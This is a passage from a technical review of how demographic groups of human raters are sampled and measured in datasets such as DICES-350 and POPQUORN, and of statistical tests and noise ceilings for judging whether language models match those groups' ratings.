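| Answer a question about a passage | 459 | 1,000 | 4,576 | 4.6 |
| Rewrite an email to be more polite | 257 | 1,429 | 2,346 | 1.6 |
| Rate how polite an email is | 506 | 3,718 | 25,042 | 6.7 |
| Total | 1,484 | 7,647 | 45,000 | |

Researchers who test simulated raters need the two rating tasks, because the reading questions have correct answers and the rewriting task produced text instead of judgments. The 2,346 rewritten emails became items in the politeness task, along with 1,372 originals from the energy company Enron. Raters gave the originals an average politeness score of 2.8 out of 5 and the rewritten emails 3.6.

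POPQUORN's comments came from Ruddit, a dataset in which each comment already had an offensiveness score. Pei and Jurgens expected people's backgrounds to matter most in borderline cases, so they took most of their comments from the middle of the range. Group differences in POPQUORN may therefore be larger than they would be for typical Reddit comments.

POPQUORN's sampling also differs from that of DICES-350, for which Aroyo and colleagues wanted similar numbers of raters from each racial group. Black people make up 22% of the final DICES-350 pool, far more than their share of the US population. The average across all POPQUORN raters is a better guide to American opinion, but small groups in POPQUORN have few raters. A sample that matches the country by sex, age and race may still differ from it in education or politics.

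Pei and Jurgens did much less filtering than the DICES team. In a trial with eight people, they removed one whose competence was very low, as estimated by a statistical model from everyone's answers. They argue that ordinary Prolific participants give good answers with little filtering. The average ratings give this some support, since they had a correlation of 0.67 with the original Ruddit scores. Agreement between individual raters was low for offensiveness (a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.29) and somewhat higher for politeness (0.43).

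### Group differences in POPQUORN

Because raters saw different comments, a simple average could make one group look stricter just because it had seen worse comments. Pei and Jurgens adjusted for this with a regression that estimates how offensive each comment is and how far each group's ratings tend to lie above or below a comparison group's, in points on the five-point scale. They did the same for politeness.

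| Group | Compared with | Offensiveness | Politeness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | Asian | +0.184 | +0.192 |
| White | Asian | −0.104 | +0.060 |
| Hispanic or Latino | Asian | −0.405 | +0.057* |
| Women | Men | −0.022* | −0.042 |
| Non-binary people | Men | −0.235 | −0.048* |
| Aged 60–64 | Aged 18–25 | +0.309 | +0.249 |
| College degree | High school | −0.015* | −0.145 |

\* Not statistically significant in the original analysis.

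Black raters gave comments higher offensiveness scores than any other racial group, while men and women hardly differed. The racial gaps are small compared with the range of the scale. Black raters' scores were less than a fifth of a point higher than Asian raters' and about 0.29 points higher than White raters'.

Unlike the Homan models, the regression has no term for each rater's personal leaning. It treats one person's 50 answers almost as if they came from 50 people, so its margins of error are too narrow. If a tenth of the variation left after accounting for the comments comes from raters' leanings, the margins should be about 2.4 times as wide (the square root of 1 + 49 × 0.1). The gap between Black and Asian raters would then no longer be statistically significant, and the larger gap between Hispanic and Asian raters would be only barely significant. A tenth is a cautious guess, because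 in DICES raters' leanings varied almost as much as the conversations' risk.

The finding about men and women holds up better. Even with the wider margins, men's and women's average ratings would differ by little more than a tenth of a point. They could still disagree about particular kinds of comment. If women found sexist jokes more offensive than men did and other insults less so, the two differences could cancel out in the average.

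Black raters and raters aged 60 to 64 gave higher scores for both offensiveness and politeness. They may have found the comments more offensive and the emails more polite, or they may use the upper end of a scale more often. A simulated rater could reproduce the second pattern by adding a little to every score, without modeling what offends people.

Pei and Jurgens also compared each racial group's average ratings with the original Ruddit scores. The correlation was 0.66 for White raters and about 0.4 for Black and Asian raters. They concluded that most of the original Ruddit raters were probably White, and that software trained on those ratings might work badly for other people.

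The result has a simpler possible explanation. In a sample that mirrors the US population, a comment with 8.7 ratings might have about six from White raters and one from a Black rater. An average of six ratings is less noisy than a single rating, so it would correlate better with any other measure of offensiveness. The standard formula for the reliability of an average of k ratings is:

reliability = kα / (1 + (k − 1)α)

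With α = 0.29, as in this task, one rating has a reliability of 0.29 and an average of six has a reliability of 0.71. A correlation is proportional to the square root of reliability. If Black and White raters had the same views, the correlation would still be about 0.42 for Black raters (0.66 × √0.29 / √0.71), compared with 0.66 for White raters. Pei and Jurgens found almost exactly this, so the lower correlation is not good evidence that the groups see the comments differently. Someone testing a simulated rater could also mistake noise for a difference between groups, because a model's answers would correlate less well with the noisier averages of small groups.

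### Questions that each design can answer

Homan and colleagues recommend that designers with limited money have each rater judge fewer items so that more people can judge each one. *Whose View of Safety?* (2025) describes a later dataset about the safety of AI-generated images that also has many ratings per item. It covers 1,000 prompts, and its raters come from intersectional groups.

More ratings per item help most when a researcher wants to know how a group judges a particular comment or conversation. A sparse design can work well for estimating a group's average over many items if enough members of the group take part. A group contrast, the difference between one group's ratings and those of another group or of all raters, is simplest to measure when both have judged the same items. Studying individuals requires many answers from each person.

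| Question | DICES-350 | DICES-990 | POPQUORN's rating tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| How does a group judge this item? | Roughly, with 21 to 25 raters in each of the four largest racial groups | By country or gender, but seldom by race | Rarely, since a small group may have one rater or none |
| What is a group's average rating? | Yes, for provocative conversations | Yes, mainly by country or gender | Yes, over 1,500 comments or 3,718 emails |
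| How far apart are two groups? | Directly, on the same 350 items | After adjusting for who rated which items | On average only, after the same adjustment |
| How does one person judge? | Yes, from 350 conversations each | Yes, from about 400 conversations each | To a limited extent, from about 50 items each |

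## What it means for a simulated rater to match a group

Suppose a developer wants to know whether a language model rates the rudeness of emails the way women do. The developer could compare the model's average rating with the women's, the spread of its ratings with the spread of theirs, or the emails it rates rudest with the ones the women rate rudest. A model can do well on one comparison and badly on another, so a claim that a model "matches" a group means little unless readers know which comparison was made.

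| Target | Exact definition | Usual score |
|---|---|---|
| Group mean | (y₁ + … + yₙ) / n for one item, where the y's are the ratings from the group's n raters | Average gap between the model's rating and the group's mean |
| Distribution | For each possible answer, the share of the n raters who chose it | A distance between two sets of shares |
| Ranking | The order of many items by group mean | Correlation across items between the model's ratings and the group's means |
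| Group contrast | One group's mean minus another's (or minus the mean of all raters) on the same items | Gap between this difference and the model's own difference when it answers as each group |
| Individual answers | The answer y that each particular person gave to each item | Error rate, or average distance from the person's answer |

A model that reproduced every person's answers exactly would also reproduce each group's distribution of answers. If the distributions were right, the group means would be too, and correct means for every group would make the rankings and contrasts between groups correct. None of these implications holds in reverse, so a model can match a group's mean without matching its distribution.

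### Passing on one target and failing on another

In an invented example, a group of women rates three comments for offensiveness from 1 to 5, and two models rate the same comments.

| | Comment 1 | Comment 2 | Comment 3 | Average error | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Women's mean | 1.5 | 2.5 | 3.5 | | |
| Model P | 2.5 | 3.5 | 4.5 | 1.0 | 1 |
| Model Q | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 0.67 | None |

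Model P ranks the comments perfectly but rates each one a point too high. Model Q is closer to the women's means on average, although it doesn't distinguish between the comments. A site that sends its 100 worst comments to human moderators would want P. Q would be better for a researcher estimating how offensive women find the site as a whole, because its overall average of 2.5 is exactly right.

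A model can come close to each group's mean and still get the difference between groups wrong. If women rate a comment 3.2 on average and men 2.8, a model that answers 3.0 for both is within 0.2 points of each mean but shows no difference between the groups. A model that answers 4.2 as a woman and 3.8 as a man is a point too high for both but gets the difference exactly right. Real differences are often so small that modest errors in the means can hide or exaggerate them. Black raters in POPQUORN scored comments about 0.29 points higher than White raters did, so a model within 0.15 points of both groups' means could show no gap or one about twice as large.

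A plain prompt produces one answer for everybody, so the model's contrast is zero, whatever the groups think.

A model can also predict a group's distribution of ratings correctly while getting individual raters' answers wrong. Suppose four women rate a comment 1, 1, 3 and 5, and a system predicts 5, 3, 1 and 1 for the same women in the same order. The predicted distribution is perfect, but the individual predictions are off by 4, 2, 2 and 4 points, an error of 0.75 on the measure Leonardelli and colleagues used, where 0 is perfect. Deriving distributions from individual predictions is safer. Ignatev and colleagues predicted each rater's answer, added up the predictions for each item, and got distributions that were competitive with other teams' entries.

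### The distance between two distributions

Occhipinti and colleagues get a comparable set of shares from a model by rescaling its probabilities for the five answer letters, from A ("not offensive at all") to E ("very offensive"), so that they add up to 1.

They then calculate the earth mover's distance (EMD). If each distribution is a row of five piles of earth, the EMD is the least work needed to turn one row into the other, where work is the amount moved times the number of steps it travels. Moving a tenth of the earth from A to B takes 0.1 units of work, and moving it from A to E takes 0.4. Some other common measures, such as the Kullback–Leibler divergence, ignore the order of the answers, so they don't distinguish a shift to a neighboring answer from a shift to a distant one.

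On a five-point scale there is a shortcut:

EMD = |P₁ − Q₁| + |P₂ − Q₂| + |P₃ − Q₃| + |P₄ − Q₄|

P₁ is the model's share on A, P₂ is its share on A and B together, and so on up to P₄, its share on A through D. Q₁ to Q₄ are the same running totals for the group. Each term is the share that has to move across the boundary between two neighbouring answers to make the two distributions match.

The largest possible distance on a scale with K points is K − 1, when one distribution is entirely on A and the other entirely on E. Occhipinti and colleagues turn the distance into a score between 0 and 1, where 1 is a perfect match:

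s = 1 − EMD / (K − 1)

To measure the effect of demographic prompting, they score the model's answers with and without the group's profile against the same human ratings:

Δs = s with the profile − s without it

A positive Δs means that naming the group moved the model's distribution closer to that group's.

### Four men, four women and one comment

The Reddit comment that four men and four women rated for offensiveness shows how the score works. It is an angry remark about laws that control what women can do with their bodies. On the scale from A to E, two men chose B and two chose C. Two women chose A, one chose C and one chose E. Both groups have the same mean, 0.375, if A counts as 0, B as 0.25 and so on up to 1 for E.

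Occhipinti and colleagues asked Meta's Llama 70B about the comment with no profile, as a man and as a woman. These are the running totals for the people and the model:

| | A | A–B | A–C | A–D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 0 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Women | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Model, no profile | 0 | 0.07 | 0.47 | 0.99 |
| Model as a man | 0.12 | 0.58 | 0.86 | 0.99 |
| Model as a woman | 0.84 | 0.97 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

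For the men and the model answering as a man, the four differences are 0.12, 0.08, 0.14 and 0.01. They add up to 0.35, so s = 1 − 0.35/4 = 0.91. For the women and the model answering as a woman, the differences are 0.34, 0.47, 0.24 and 0.25, which add up to 1.30 and give an s of 0.67. The same sums for every pairing, and for an imaginary model that gives each answer a probability of 20%, come out as follows:

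| Model's answers | Mean rating | s with men | s with women |
|---|---|---|---|
| No profile | 0.62 | 0.76 | 0.64 |
| As a man | 0.36 | 0.91 | 0.80 |
| As a woman | 0.05 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| 20% on each answer | 0.50 | 0.78 | 0.85 |

Naming the group helps in both cases, with Δs about 0.16 for the men and 0.04 for the women. But judged by the mean, it makes the match worse for the women. The model's mean is 0.24 above theirs without a profile and 0.33 below with one. The woman profile puts 84% of the probability on "not offensive at all", which matches the answers of only two of the four women.

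The model also matches the women's answers better when it answers as a man (0.80) than as a woman (0.67). A developer who looked only at Δs would conclude that the woman profile worked.

The imaginary model, whose prediction doesn't depend on the comment, scores higher than all three real predictions for the women. A score based on distance favours spread-out predictions when the group is split. It also makes groups hard to compare. A model that puts all its probability on one answer can score at most 0.88 with these men and 0.63 with these women, because the women disagree more. Occhipinti and colleagues know about this problem and check their results with mode accuracy, which counts only whether the model's likeliest answer is the group's most common one. On that measure the woman profile succeeds here, since its likeliest answer and the women's most common answer are both A.

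A high s guarantees a close mean, since the gap between the means on the 0-to-1 scale can't exceed 1 − s. If s is 0.91, for example, the gap is at most 0.09. But a model can have a high s and still misrepresent how the group differs from other people. Suppose a group agrees with everyone else that a comment deserves a 3, and the model answers 4 with no profile and 3 with the group's profile. Δs is positive, but the model's answers show a one-point difference between the group and other people that doesn't exist. Occhipinti and colleagues, who apply s to 23 language models, therefore also compare the shift that each profile causes with the group's actual distance from the average of all raters.

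### Tests of whether a model can replace a rater

A developer can't judge from a score such as 0.8 whether a model is good enough to use. Human raters also disagree with one another, so the natural standard is how well one more human rater would have done. Two statistical tests use this standard.

Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, propose the Alt-Test, which compares the model with each human rater in turn:

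1. Set one rater aside.
2. For each item, work out what share of the remaining raters gave the same answer as the model, and what share gave the same answer as the absent rater. (For numerical ratings, use the typical distance from the remaining raters instead.)
3. Count the items on which the model did at least as well as the rater, and those on which the rater did at least as well as the model. Ties count for both.
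4. Test whether the model's share of items is significantly higher than the rater's share minus an allowance for the lower cost of using a model. The allowance is 0.1 for crowd workers and 0.2 for experts.
5. Repeat for every rater, correcting for the number of tests. The model passes if it beats at least half of the raters.

The three researchers prove that the ideal model under this test always gives the majority label, or the mean on a numerical scale. With labels, such a model never loses to the absent rater, because it gives the same answer and ties if that rater was in the majority, and agrees with more of the other raters if that rater was in the minority.

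That makes the Alt-Test a poor test of how well a model matches a minority's views. In the invented panel above, with seven city raters and three rural ones, a model that answered like the rural raters could beat at most those three, so it would fail even if it reproduced rural opinion exactly.

A model can also pass the test while ignoring the items. In one dataset that Calderon and colleagues used, raters scored how consistent a summary was with its source, and the majority score was 5 out of 5 for 89% of summaries. A model that always answered 5 would pass because it would tie so often, though its answers would have no useful correlation with people's. The researchers suggest giving more weight to rarer labels and, for subjective tasks, to raters from minority groups or to items that a single rater flagged.

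The AltRA-Test, from Omar and colleagues, measures agreement within a panel and doesn't need to know who gave which rating. Each of its 300 rounds draws items at random, with repeats allowed, and picks three human ratings for each. It calculates Krippendorff's alpha for these all-human panels (R_h), replaces one rating per item with the model's, and calculates alpha again (R_m). The model may lower agreement by no more than a margin:

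margin = c × (k_c / k) × (1 − R_h)

Here k is the number of ratings in a panel, and k_c is the panel size for which the researchers chose c. Replacing one rating in ten changes agreement less than replacing one in three, so the margin is smaller for larger panels. With their usual settings, c = 0.1 and k = k_c = 3, the margin is a tenth of the human disagreement. The model passes if R_m plus the margin exceeds R_h in at least 95% of rounds.

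In the group-wise variant, each panel contains raters from only one group, so the model has to agree with Black raters, for example, as well as a typical Black rater does. This variant needs at least three ratings per item from the group. DICES-350 has enough for every group that Omar and colleagues tested, whereas a POPQUORN comment might have only one rating from a Black person.

### Why three models failed among Latinx raters

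Omar and colleagues tested 11 models on DICES-350. Four passed with all raters pooled, but only one of them, Gemma-3-12B, also passed in all 13 groups. The other three, Gemini-3.1 Pro, GPT-5.6 Terra and GPT-5.6 Luna, failed among the 22 Latinx raters, and only Luna failed in any other group. The researchers conclude that these three models are misaligned with Latinx raters, but the test itself could explain much of the result.

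A model can fail this test without being worse than a person, because an uncertain result counts as a failure. In the pooled test, GPT-5.6 Terra lowered agreement from 0.20 to 0.19, and the margin allowed a drop of 0.08. A typical round was therefore about 0.07 inside the margin, but the 5th percentile of rounds, which decides the verdict, was inside by only 0.01. Among Latinx raters, the 5th percentile was slightly outside the margin for the three models that failed. If rounds varied about as much there as in the pooled test, a typical round was still roughly 0.05 inside the margin. The best estimate would then be that all three models were within the margin, but the data were too noisy to prove it.

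The Latinx test was also the strictest of the 13, because the margin shrinks as raters in a group agree more with one another, and Latinx raters agreed the most.

| Group | Raters | Agreement (R_h) | Margin | Lowest agreement allowed between model and raters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 30 | 0.14 | 0.086 | 0.01 |
| Everyone | 123 | 0.20 | 0.080 | 0.08 |
| Black | 29 | 0.24 | 0.076 | 0.13 |
| Latinx | 22 | 0.25 | 0.075 | 0.14 |

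The last column follows from the size of the panel. Three people form three pairs, and replacing one person with the model changes two of them. If the model uses each answer about as often as people do, the panel loses two-thirds of the gap between human–human and model–human agreement. The gap can therefore be at most one and a half times the margin. (In practice a model needs to do better than this, because it has to pass in 95% of rounds.)

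The margin is only 0.005 smaller for the Latinx raters than for the whole pool, which matters little by itself but could change a very close result. Most of the extra difficulty comes from the higher agreement the model has to keep up with. A model whose agreement with every group was 0.12 would easily meet the threshold for White raters but miss the one for Latinx raters.

The test is partly meant to set a higher bar for groups whose members agree more, since a stand-in for one of them should agree more too. But this makes a failure in the most united group weak evidence that the model treats that group worse than others. A pass among White raters is also unimpressive when a model needs to agree with them only slightly more than chance. Omar and colleagues advise using the test only where human agreement is at least 0.2, and eight of their 13 groups fall below that.

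The bar is almost as high among Black raters as among Latinx raters, yet Gemini-3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Terra both passed among Black raters, so the bar isn't the whole explanation. Omar and colleagues' test includes the 19 raters whom the DICES team removed for poor work, six of them Black and none Latinx. Careless raters lower a group's agreement and are easy for a model to match or beat, so they may have helped these models pass among Black raters.

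The number of raters in a group matters less than the number of conversations, which was the same for every group. In the researchers' simulations with 200 items, models that were better than the human raters passed 96% of the time with three raters per item and 99% with 12. The two models that failed only among Latinx raters passed among the 16 multiracial raters and the seven people whose education was listed as "other".

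The test doesn't measure one effect of group size. Every round draws new conversations but takes its ratings from the same 22 Latinx raters, so the result describes those 22 people, and another 22 might have produced a different one.

Passing 13 tests is also harder than passing one. If the tests were independent, a model with a 95% chance of passing each would pass all 13 only 51% of the time. The true figure is probably higher, because each rater belongs to four of the groups and the model's answers are the same in every test. Gemma-3-12B passed the pooled test by the widest margin (0.04, compared with 0.03 for Gemini and 0.01 for each GPT model), so it was the most likely to pass all 13.

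Reasonable changes to the method can also reverse a result this close. With panels of ten instead of three, seven models pass the pooled test instead of four. A different prompt raised the agreement of panels that included Gemini-3.1 Pro from 0.14 to 0.20. On the same pooled ratings, nine of the 11 models pass the Alt-Test, but only two pass the Statistical Turing Test, which requires a model to be indistinguishable from a human rater.

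The failures are therefore a reason to collect more Latinx ratings, and not yet a finding about how these models treat Latinx people's views.

### What a pass in every group leaves open

Gemma-3-12B's success should be interpreted as carefully as the other models' failures. Omar and colleagues gave each model the task and the rating guidelines, and took one answer per conversation. Gemma therefore passed in all 13 groups with the same answers, so its contrast between any two groups is zero. Most Black raters called the lynching-tree conversation unsafe and most White raters did not, so no single answer could match the majority of both groups. Gemma still passed in both because the test averages over 300 conversations and allows some loss of agreement.

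A model can also pass without matching a group's distribution of answers. For example, a model that always gave the Latinx majority's answer would raise agreement among Latinx raters and pass, even though it never gave the answers of those who disagreed. Omar and colleagues propose an equivalence variant that fails a model for raising agreement too much as well as for lowering it. The Statistical Turing Test has the same two-sided rule, and Gemma fails it on the pooled ratings because it made the panels agree more.

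Two-sided tests need much more data. In simulations of the equivalence variant, a model exactly as noisy as the human raters passed only 36% of the time with 200 items and 52% with 300. DICES-350 has 350 conversations, so even a model that perfectly simulated a typical rater would fail almost half the time.

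## How precisely the datasets measure a group's view

A developer who scores a model against the Black raters in DICES-350 is comparing it with the answers of 23 people. Another 23 Black raters would have answered somewhat differently, and the same model would have received a different score. Their answers are therefore an estimate of the group's view, and the margin of error is wide for small groups.

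### One group's answer to one item

Suppose that a share p of a group would call a conversation unsafe, and that n members of the group, picked at random, judge it. The share among those n people will typically miss p by about one standard error:

standard error = √(p(1 − p) / n)

Each answer counts as 1 (unsafe) or 0 (safe) and has a variance of p(1 − p). Averaging n independent answers divides that variance by n, and the square root converts it back into a share. About 95% of samples fall within 1.96 standard errors of p. The error is largest when the group is evenly split, as here:

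| Group in DICES-350 | Raters | Standard error | 95% margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone kept | 104 | 0.05 | ±10 points |
| Women | 57 | 0.07 | ±13 points |
| Black raters | 23 | 0.10 | ±20 points |
| One race in one age group | 8 | 0.18 | ±35 points |

Eight raters is roughly the average for a combination of an age group and one of the four largest racial groups (91 raters in 12 combinations). A ninth rater would narrow the margin only to ±33 points. The formula is also rough for groups this small. If four of eight raters answer "unsafe", an exact calculation gives a range from 16% to 84%.

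In the lynching-tree conversation, the gap between Black and White raters was 34 points, but each group's share has a standard error of almost 10 points, so the 95% confidence interval for the gap runs from about 7 to 60 points. This conversation is also one of 350. Even if the two groups held identical views about all of them, as many as about 17 could still show a gap that passed the usual significance test, and a search for large gaps would find those first.

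A margin of ±10 points for a single group would take about 96 raters from that group. That margin covers only random sampling error. Aroyo and colleagues recruited people willing to do rating work, who may differ from the rest of their demographic group in ways the formula doesn't account for.

### More conversations cannot replace more people

Averaging over many items removes part of the error. A rating has a part that depends on the item, a part that reflects the rater's general leaning, and a residual, which covers everything else, such as a personal reaction to that item or a slip of the mouse. If R raters from a group all judge the same I items, the variance of the group's overall average is about:

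variance = (rater variance) / R + (residual variance) / (R × I)

Each rating has its own independent residual, so the residuals average out over all R × I ratings. But each rater's leaning is the same for every item, so the dataset contains only R independent leanings. As I grows, the second term shrinks toward zero, but the first does not change.

To illustrate the size of the effect with invented figures, suppose the share of conversations that each rater calls unsafe has a standard deviation of 20 percentage points between people (a variance of 0.04), and the residual variance is 0.16.

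| Raters | Conversations each | Ratings | Standard error of group average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 23 | 1 | 23 | 9.3 points |
| 23 | 350 | 8,050 | 4.2 points |
| 23 | 3,500 | 80,500 | 4.2 points |
| 161 | 50 | 8,050 | 1.6 points |

Using ten times as many conversations makes no visible difference to the standard error, but spreading the same 8,050 ratings over 161 people cuts it by more than half. Treating the 8,050 ratings as independent would give a standard error of about 0.5 points, roughly an eighth of the correct value.

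The difference between two groups includes the error in both groups' estimates. With these figures, the average "unsafe" rates of 23 Black and 25 White raters would have to differ by about 11 percentage points to be distinguishable from chance, even when averaged over all 350 conversations.

The formula treats the items as fixed. Extra conversations still help researchers generalize to conversations outside the dataset, or test whether a model ranks items the way a demographic group does.

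### The Black raters of a POPQUORN comment

In POPQUORN's offensiveness task, each comment has 8.7 ratings on average. If 13% of raters are Black and comments are assigned to raters without regard to race, a comment has about 1.1 Black raters on average (8.7 × 0.13) and about a 30% chance of having none (0.87^8.7).

| Black raters | Share of comments | Out of 1,500 comments |
|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | About 450 |
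| One | 39% | About 580 |
| Two | 22% | About 330 |
| Three or more | 9% | About 140 |

The 13% is close to the share of Black raters in the data. Alipour, Sen and colleagues (2024) report 13.1% in *Robustness and Confounders in the Demographic Alignment of LLMs with Human Perceptions*, counting only Asian, Black and White raters. The share among all raters must be slightly lower, so slightly more than 30% of comments probably have no Black rater. They report 7.9% for Asian raters, which would leave about half of the comments without one. The politeness task has only 6.7 ratings per email, so about 39% of its emails would have no Black rater.

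Only about 140 of POPQUORN's 1,500 comments would have the three Black raters that the group-wise test from Omar and colleagues requires. The rest would have two, one or none, so any average for Black raters on those comments would come from at most two people.

POPQUORN measures a group's overall average more precisely than DICES-350 does, because under the variance formula precision depends most on the number of raters. An estimated 34 of the 262 raters in POPQUORN's offensiveness task are Black, compared with 23 in DICES-350.

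### The best score a perfect model could get

Even a simulated rater that correctly predicted what share of a group would call each conversation unsafe would not exactly match the recorded shares, because those contain sampling error. On conversations that split the group evenly, its average error would be about 8 percentage points if the recorded share came from 23 raters and 14 points if it came from eight. With a single rater, the recorded share can only be 0% or 100%, so the error would always be 50 points.

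The noise ceiling is the highest correlation we can expect from a perfect model. It equals the square root of the reliability of the group's average. This result follows from the formula used earlier for POPQUORN's Ruddit comparison.

The formula works well on DICES. *Annotation alignment* (Movva, Koh and Pierson, 2024) split 112 of the DICES-350 raters at random into two halves, and the halves' average ratings had a correlation of 0.95. That implies a reliability of about 0.25 for a single rating. The formula then predicts that the correlation with everyone's average should be 0.50 for one rater and 0.71 for the average of three. The paper found 0.51 for the median rater and 0.72 for three.

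| Human reference | Ratings per item | Reliability | Noise ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| DICES-350, 112 raters | 112 | 0.97 | 0.99 |
| DICES-350, Black raters | 23 | 0.88 | 0.94 |
| DICES-350, one race in one age group | 8 | 0.73 | 0.85 |
| POPQUORN offensiveness, all raters | 8.7 | 0.78 | 0.88 |
| POPQUORN offensiveness, one Black rater | 1 | 0.29 | 0.54 |

(The rows for single groups assume that members of a group agree with one another about as much as raters in general do.)

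A developer can correct for the ceiling by dividing by it:

corrected correlation = observed correlation / √reliability

A model that correlates at 0.45 with single Black raters in POPQUORN would have a corrected correlation of 0.83. The division magnifies any error in the 0.45, and underestimating the reliability can push the result above 1, so the corrected correlation needs its own margin of error.

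Squared errors have a similar correction. If s is the share of n raters who chose "unsafe", the developer subtracts s(1 − s)/(n − 1) from the model's squared error on each item and then averages the results. This requires at least two raters per item, because a single answer contains no information about how much the group disagrees.

Researchers can also use the formula before they collect anything. *PainterBench* (2026), a test in which people rate drawings by language models, sets a target reliability of 0.75, which requires this many raters per item:

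k = 3(1 − α) / α, rounded up

Here α is the reliability of one rating. In an older collection of drawings that *PainterBench* cites, α was 0.39 for creativity, and the average of eight ratings had a reliability of 0.84. With POPQUORN's α of 0.29, k is also eight. To get eight Black raters per comment from a sample that mirrors the US population, Pei and Jurgens would have needed about 62 raters per comment, or 93,000 ratings instead of the 13,036 they collected. Recruiting Black raters directly would have taken 12,000 ratings.

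### GPT-4 and ten groups of raters

Movva and colleagues tested whether language models matched some groups in DICES better than others. They asked five models to rate each conversation from 1 (completely safe) to 5 (definitely unsafe). OpenAI's GPT-4 had the highest correlation with the share of raters who chose "unsafe", at 0.61.

Since the ceiling for that comparison is 0.99, noise in the ratings explains almost none of the shortfall. The disagreements also had a pattern. GPT-4 gave a safe rating to 27 conversations that most raters called unsafe. In 17 of them, the chatbot had given advice that looked harmless, such as recommending honest communication to a user who was cheating on their wife. GPT-4 was stricter than the raters on another 21 conversations, most of which involved stereotypes or replies that didn't object to a user's prejudice.

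The comparison between groups was much less clear. Movva and colleagues divided the 112 raters by race and gender into ten groups of about 11 people each and calculated GPT-4's correlation with each group's average. They then shuffled the demographic labels among the raters 5,000 times, recalculating the correlations each time. This is a fair test for small groups because each shuffled group is the same size as the real one, so its average is just as noisy.

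Each of the ten real correlations fell inside the range that covered 99% of the shuffled correlations for that group. But the ranges were wide. The range for Latinx women ran from 0.44 to 0.64, so GPT-4 could have matched them noticeably worse than it matched other people without the test detecting it. Movva and colleagues concluded that DICES was too small to settle the question, even though it is large enough to show that groups rate conversations differently. Testing a newer model on DICES would have the same limitation, because the raters would be the same.

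They also found that individual raters' correlations with GPT-4 had a standard deviation of 0.107 across the whole pool and between 0.075 (Latinx women) and 0.132 (Asian men) within groups. Race and gender are therefore weak predictors of how well GPT-4 matches a particular person. Small differences between groups could still exist, since they would hardly change the spread within each group.

In a final test, GPT-4 had to say which of two racial groups found a conversation more unsafe. Its answers barely correlated with the real gaps between White raters and Black, Asian or Latinx raters. When told to answer as a particular group, it usually gave the same rating as before, and the changes it did make did not follow the group's real ratings.

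Predicting the gaps was a hard test because each gap includes the sampling error of both groups. With 25 raters in each group and the residual variance assumed earlier, that error has a standard deviation of about 11 points. If the real gaps had a standard deviation of only 5 points across conversations, the noise ceiling would be about 0.4, and a model whose true correlation with the gaps was 0.25 would score about 0.10, which is barely distinguishable from zero with 350 conversations. GPT-4 clearly could not predict the gaps well, but it might have had a slight ability to do so.

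Movva and colleagues removed 11 raters who disagreed with the majority on more than 80% of conversations, which left 112. Other analyses use 104 or 123. Removing people because they disagree also raises the noise ceiling.

### Group differences that change direction

If a single dataset is too small, the obvious next step is to look for the same difference in several. Alipour and colleagues did this with five datasets about offensive language and hate speech, 219,359 ratings in all. They asked GPT-4o mini and Gemini 1.5 Flash for ratings without naming a group, and compared the answers with each group's average. These are the correlations for GPT-4o mini:

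| Dataset | Asian | Black | Hispanic | White |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Annotators with Attitudes | – | 0.72 | – | 0.80 |
| Measuring Hate Speech | 0.39 | 0.42 | 0.43 | 0.47 |
| NLPositionality | 0.65 | 0.41 | 0.59 | 0.66 |
| POPQUORN | 0.48 | 0.42 | – | 0.67 |
| Social Bias Inference Corpus | 0.49 | 0.45 | 0.61 | 0.59 |

Most of the differences in how well the models matched demographic groups were inconsistent across datasets or random samples. The models matched White raters better than Hispanic raters in two datasets and slightly worse in a third. They matched women better than men in four datasets and men better in the fifth. In POPQUORN, the difference between men and women changed sign when Alipour and colleagues drew new random samples from the same ratings.

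The only difference that went the same way in all five datasets was that simulated raters matched Black raters worse than White raters. But White raters are the larger group in every dataset, so noise alone would produce a gap in that direction each time, as it could in the Ruddit comparison.

One can estimate how much of the gap in POPQUORN comes from noise by assuming that single ratings are equally reliable in every group and counting only comments with at least one rater from the group. The corrected correlations are then roughly 0.84 for Asian raters, 0.78 for White raters and 0.71 for Black raters. The gap between White and Black raters shrinks from 0.25 to about 0.07, and the correlation for Asian raters moves from well below that for White raters to slightly above it.

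Alipour and colleagues also avoided noisy averages by using a regression to predict whether a model gave exactly the same answer as each individual rater. With their full set of controls, the odds of a match were about 11% lower for Black raters than for White raters. Because about 60% of answers matched overall, that is a difference of around three percentage points. The regression has no term for each rater's personal leaning, so its margins of error are too narrow. A small gap between Black and White raters seems likely, but these datasets are not precise enough to establish its size.

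The same regression shows how little the groups explain. With only gender, race and the dataset as predictors, its pseudo-R² (a rough measure of fit, where 0 means that the predictors are useless) was 0.015. It rose to 0.213 after the researchers added:

- how much raters disagreed about the comment;
- how sensitive each rater was, compared with others who rated the same comment;
- how closely the rater agreed with their own group;
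- the offensiveness label.

The models matched sensitive raters more often, and matched all raters less often on comments that divided people. Some of that drop is unavoidable, since no single answer can match raters who disagree. Still, these two effects could explain why the datasets contradict each other. If the Hispanic raters in one dataset happen to be more sensitive or to see clearer cases, a model will seem to favor Hispanic people in that dataset but not in others.

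### Spending a budget on items or on raters

Several teams have studied how to divide a fixed number of ratings between items and raters. In *Forest vs Tree*, Pandita, Korn and colleagues (2025) simulated a comparison between two models, one slightly worse than the other, and varied the number of items and ratings per item to see which combinations were enough to tell the models apart reliably. For every dataset they tried, 1,000 ratings or fewer were enough on at least one measure, almost always with more than ten ratings per item.

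The best balance between more items and more raters per item depends on the measure. Korn and Welty (2026, *Building better AI benchmarks*) explain that more items help most when a developer compares models with the majority label, and more raters help most when the developer wants the full range of opinion. *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* (2024) found that as many as 100 ratings per item could give more reproducible results than fewer ratings on more items.

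In machine translation, however, *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* (2024) found that rankings of systems were more stable when researchers collected one rating for each document than when they collected two ratings for half as many documents. The conflict is smaller than it seems, because the researchers wanted to know which system was better overall, not how a group viewed each item, and had at most three ratings per item to work with.

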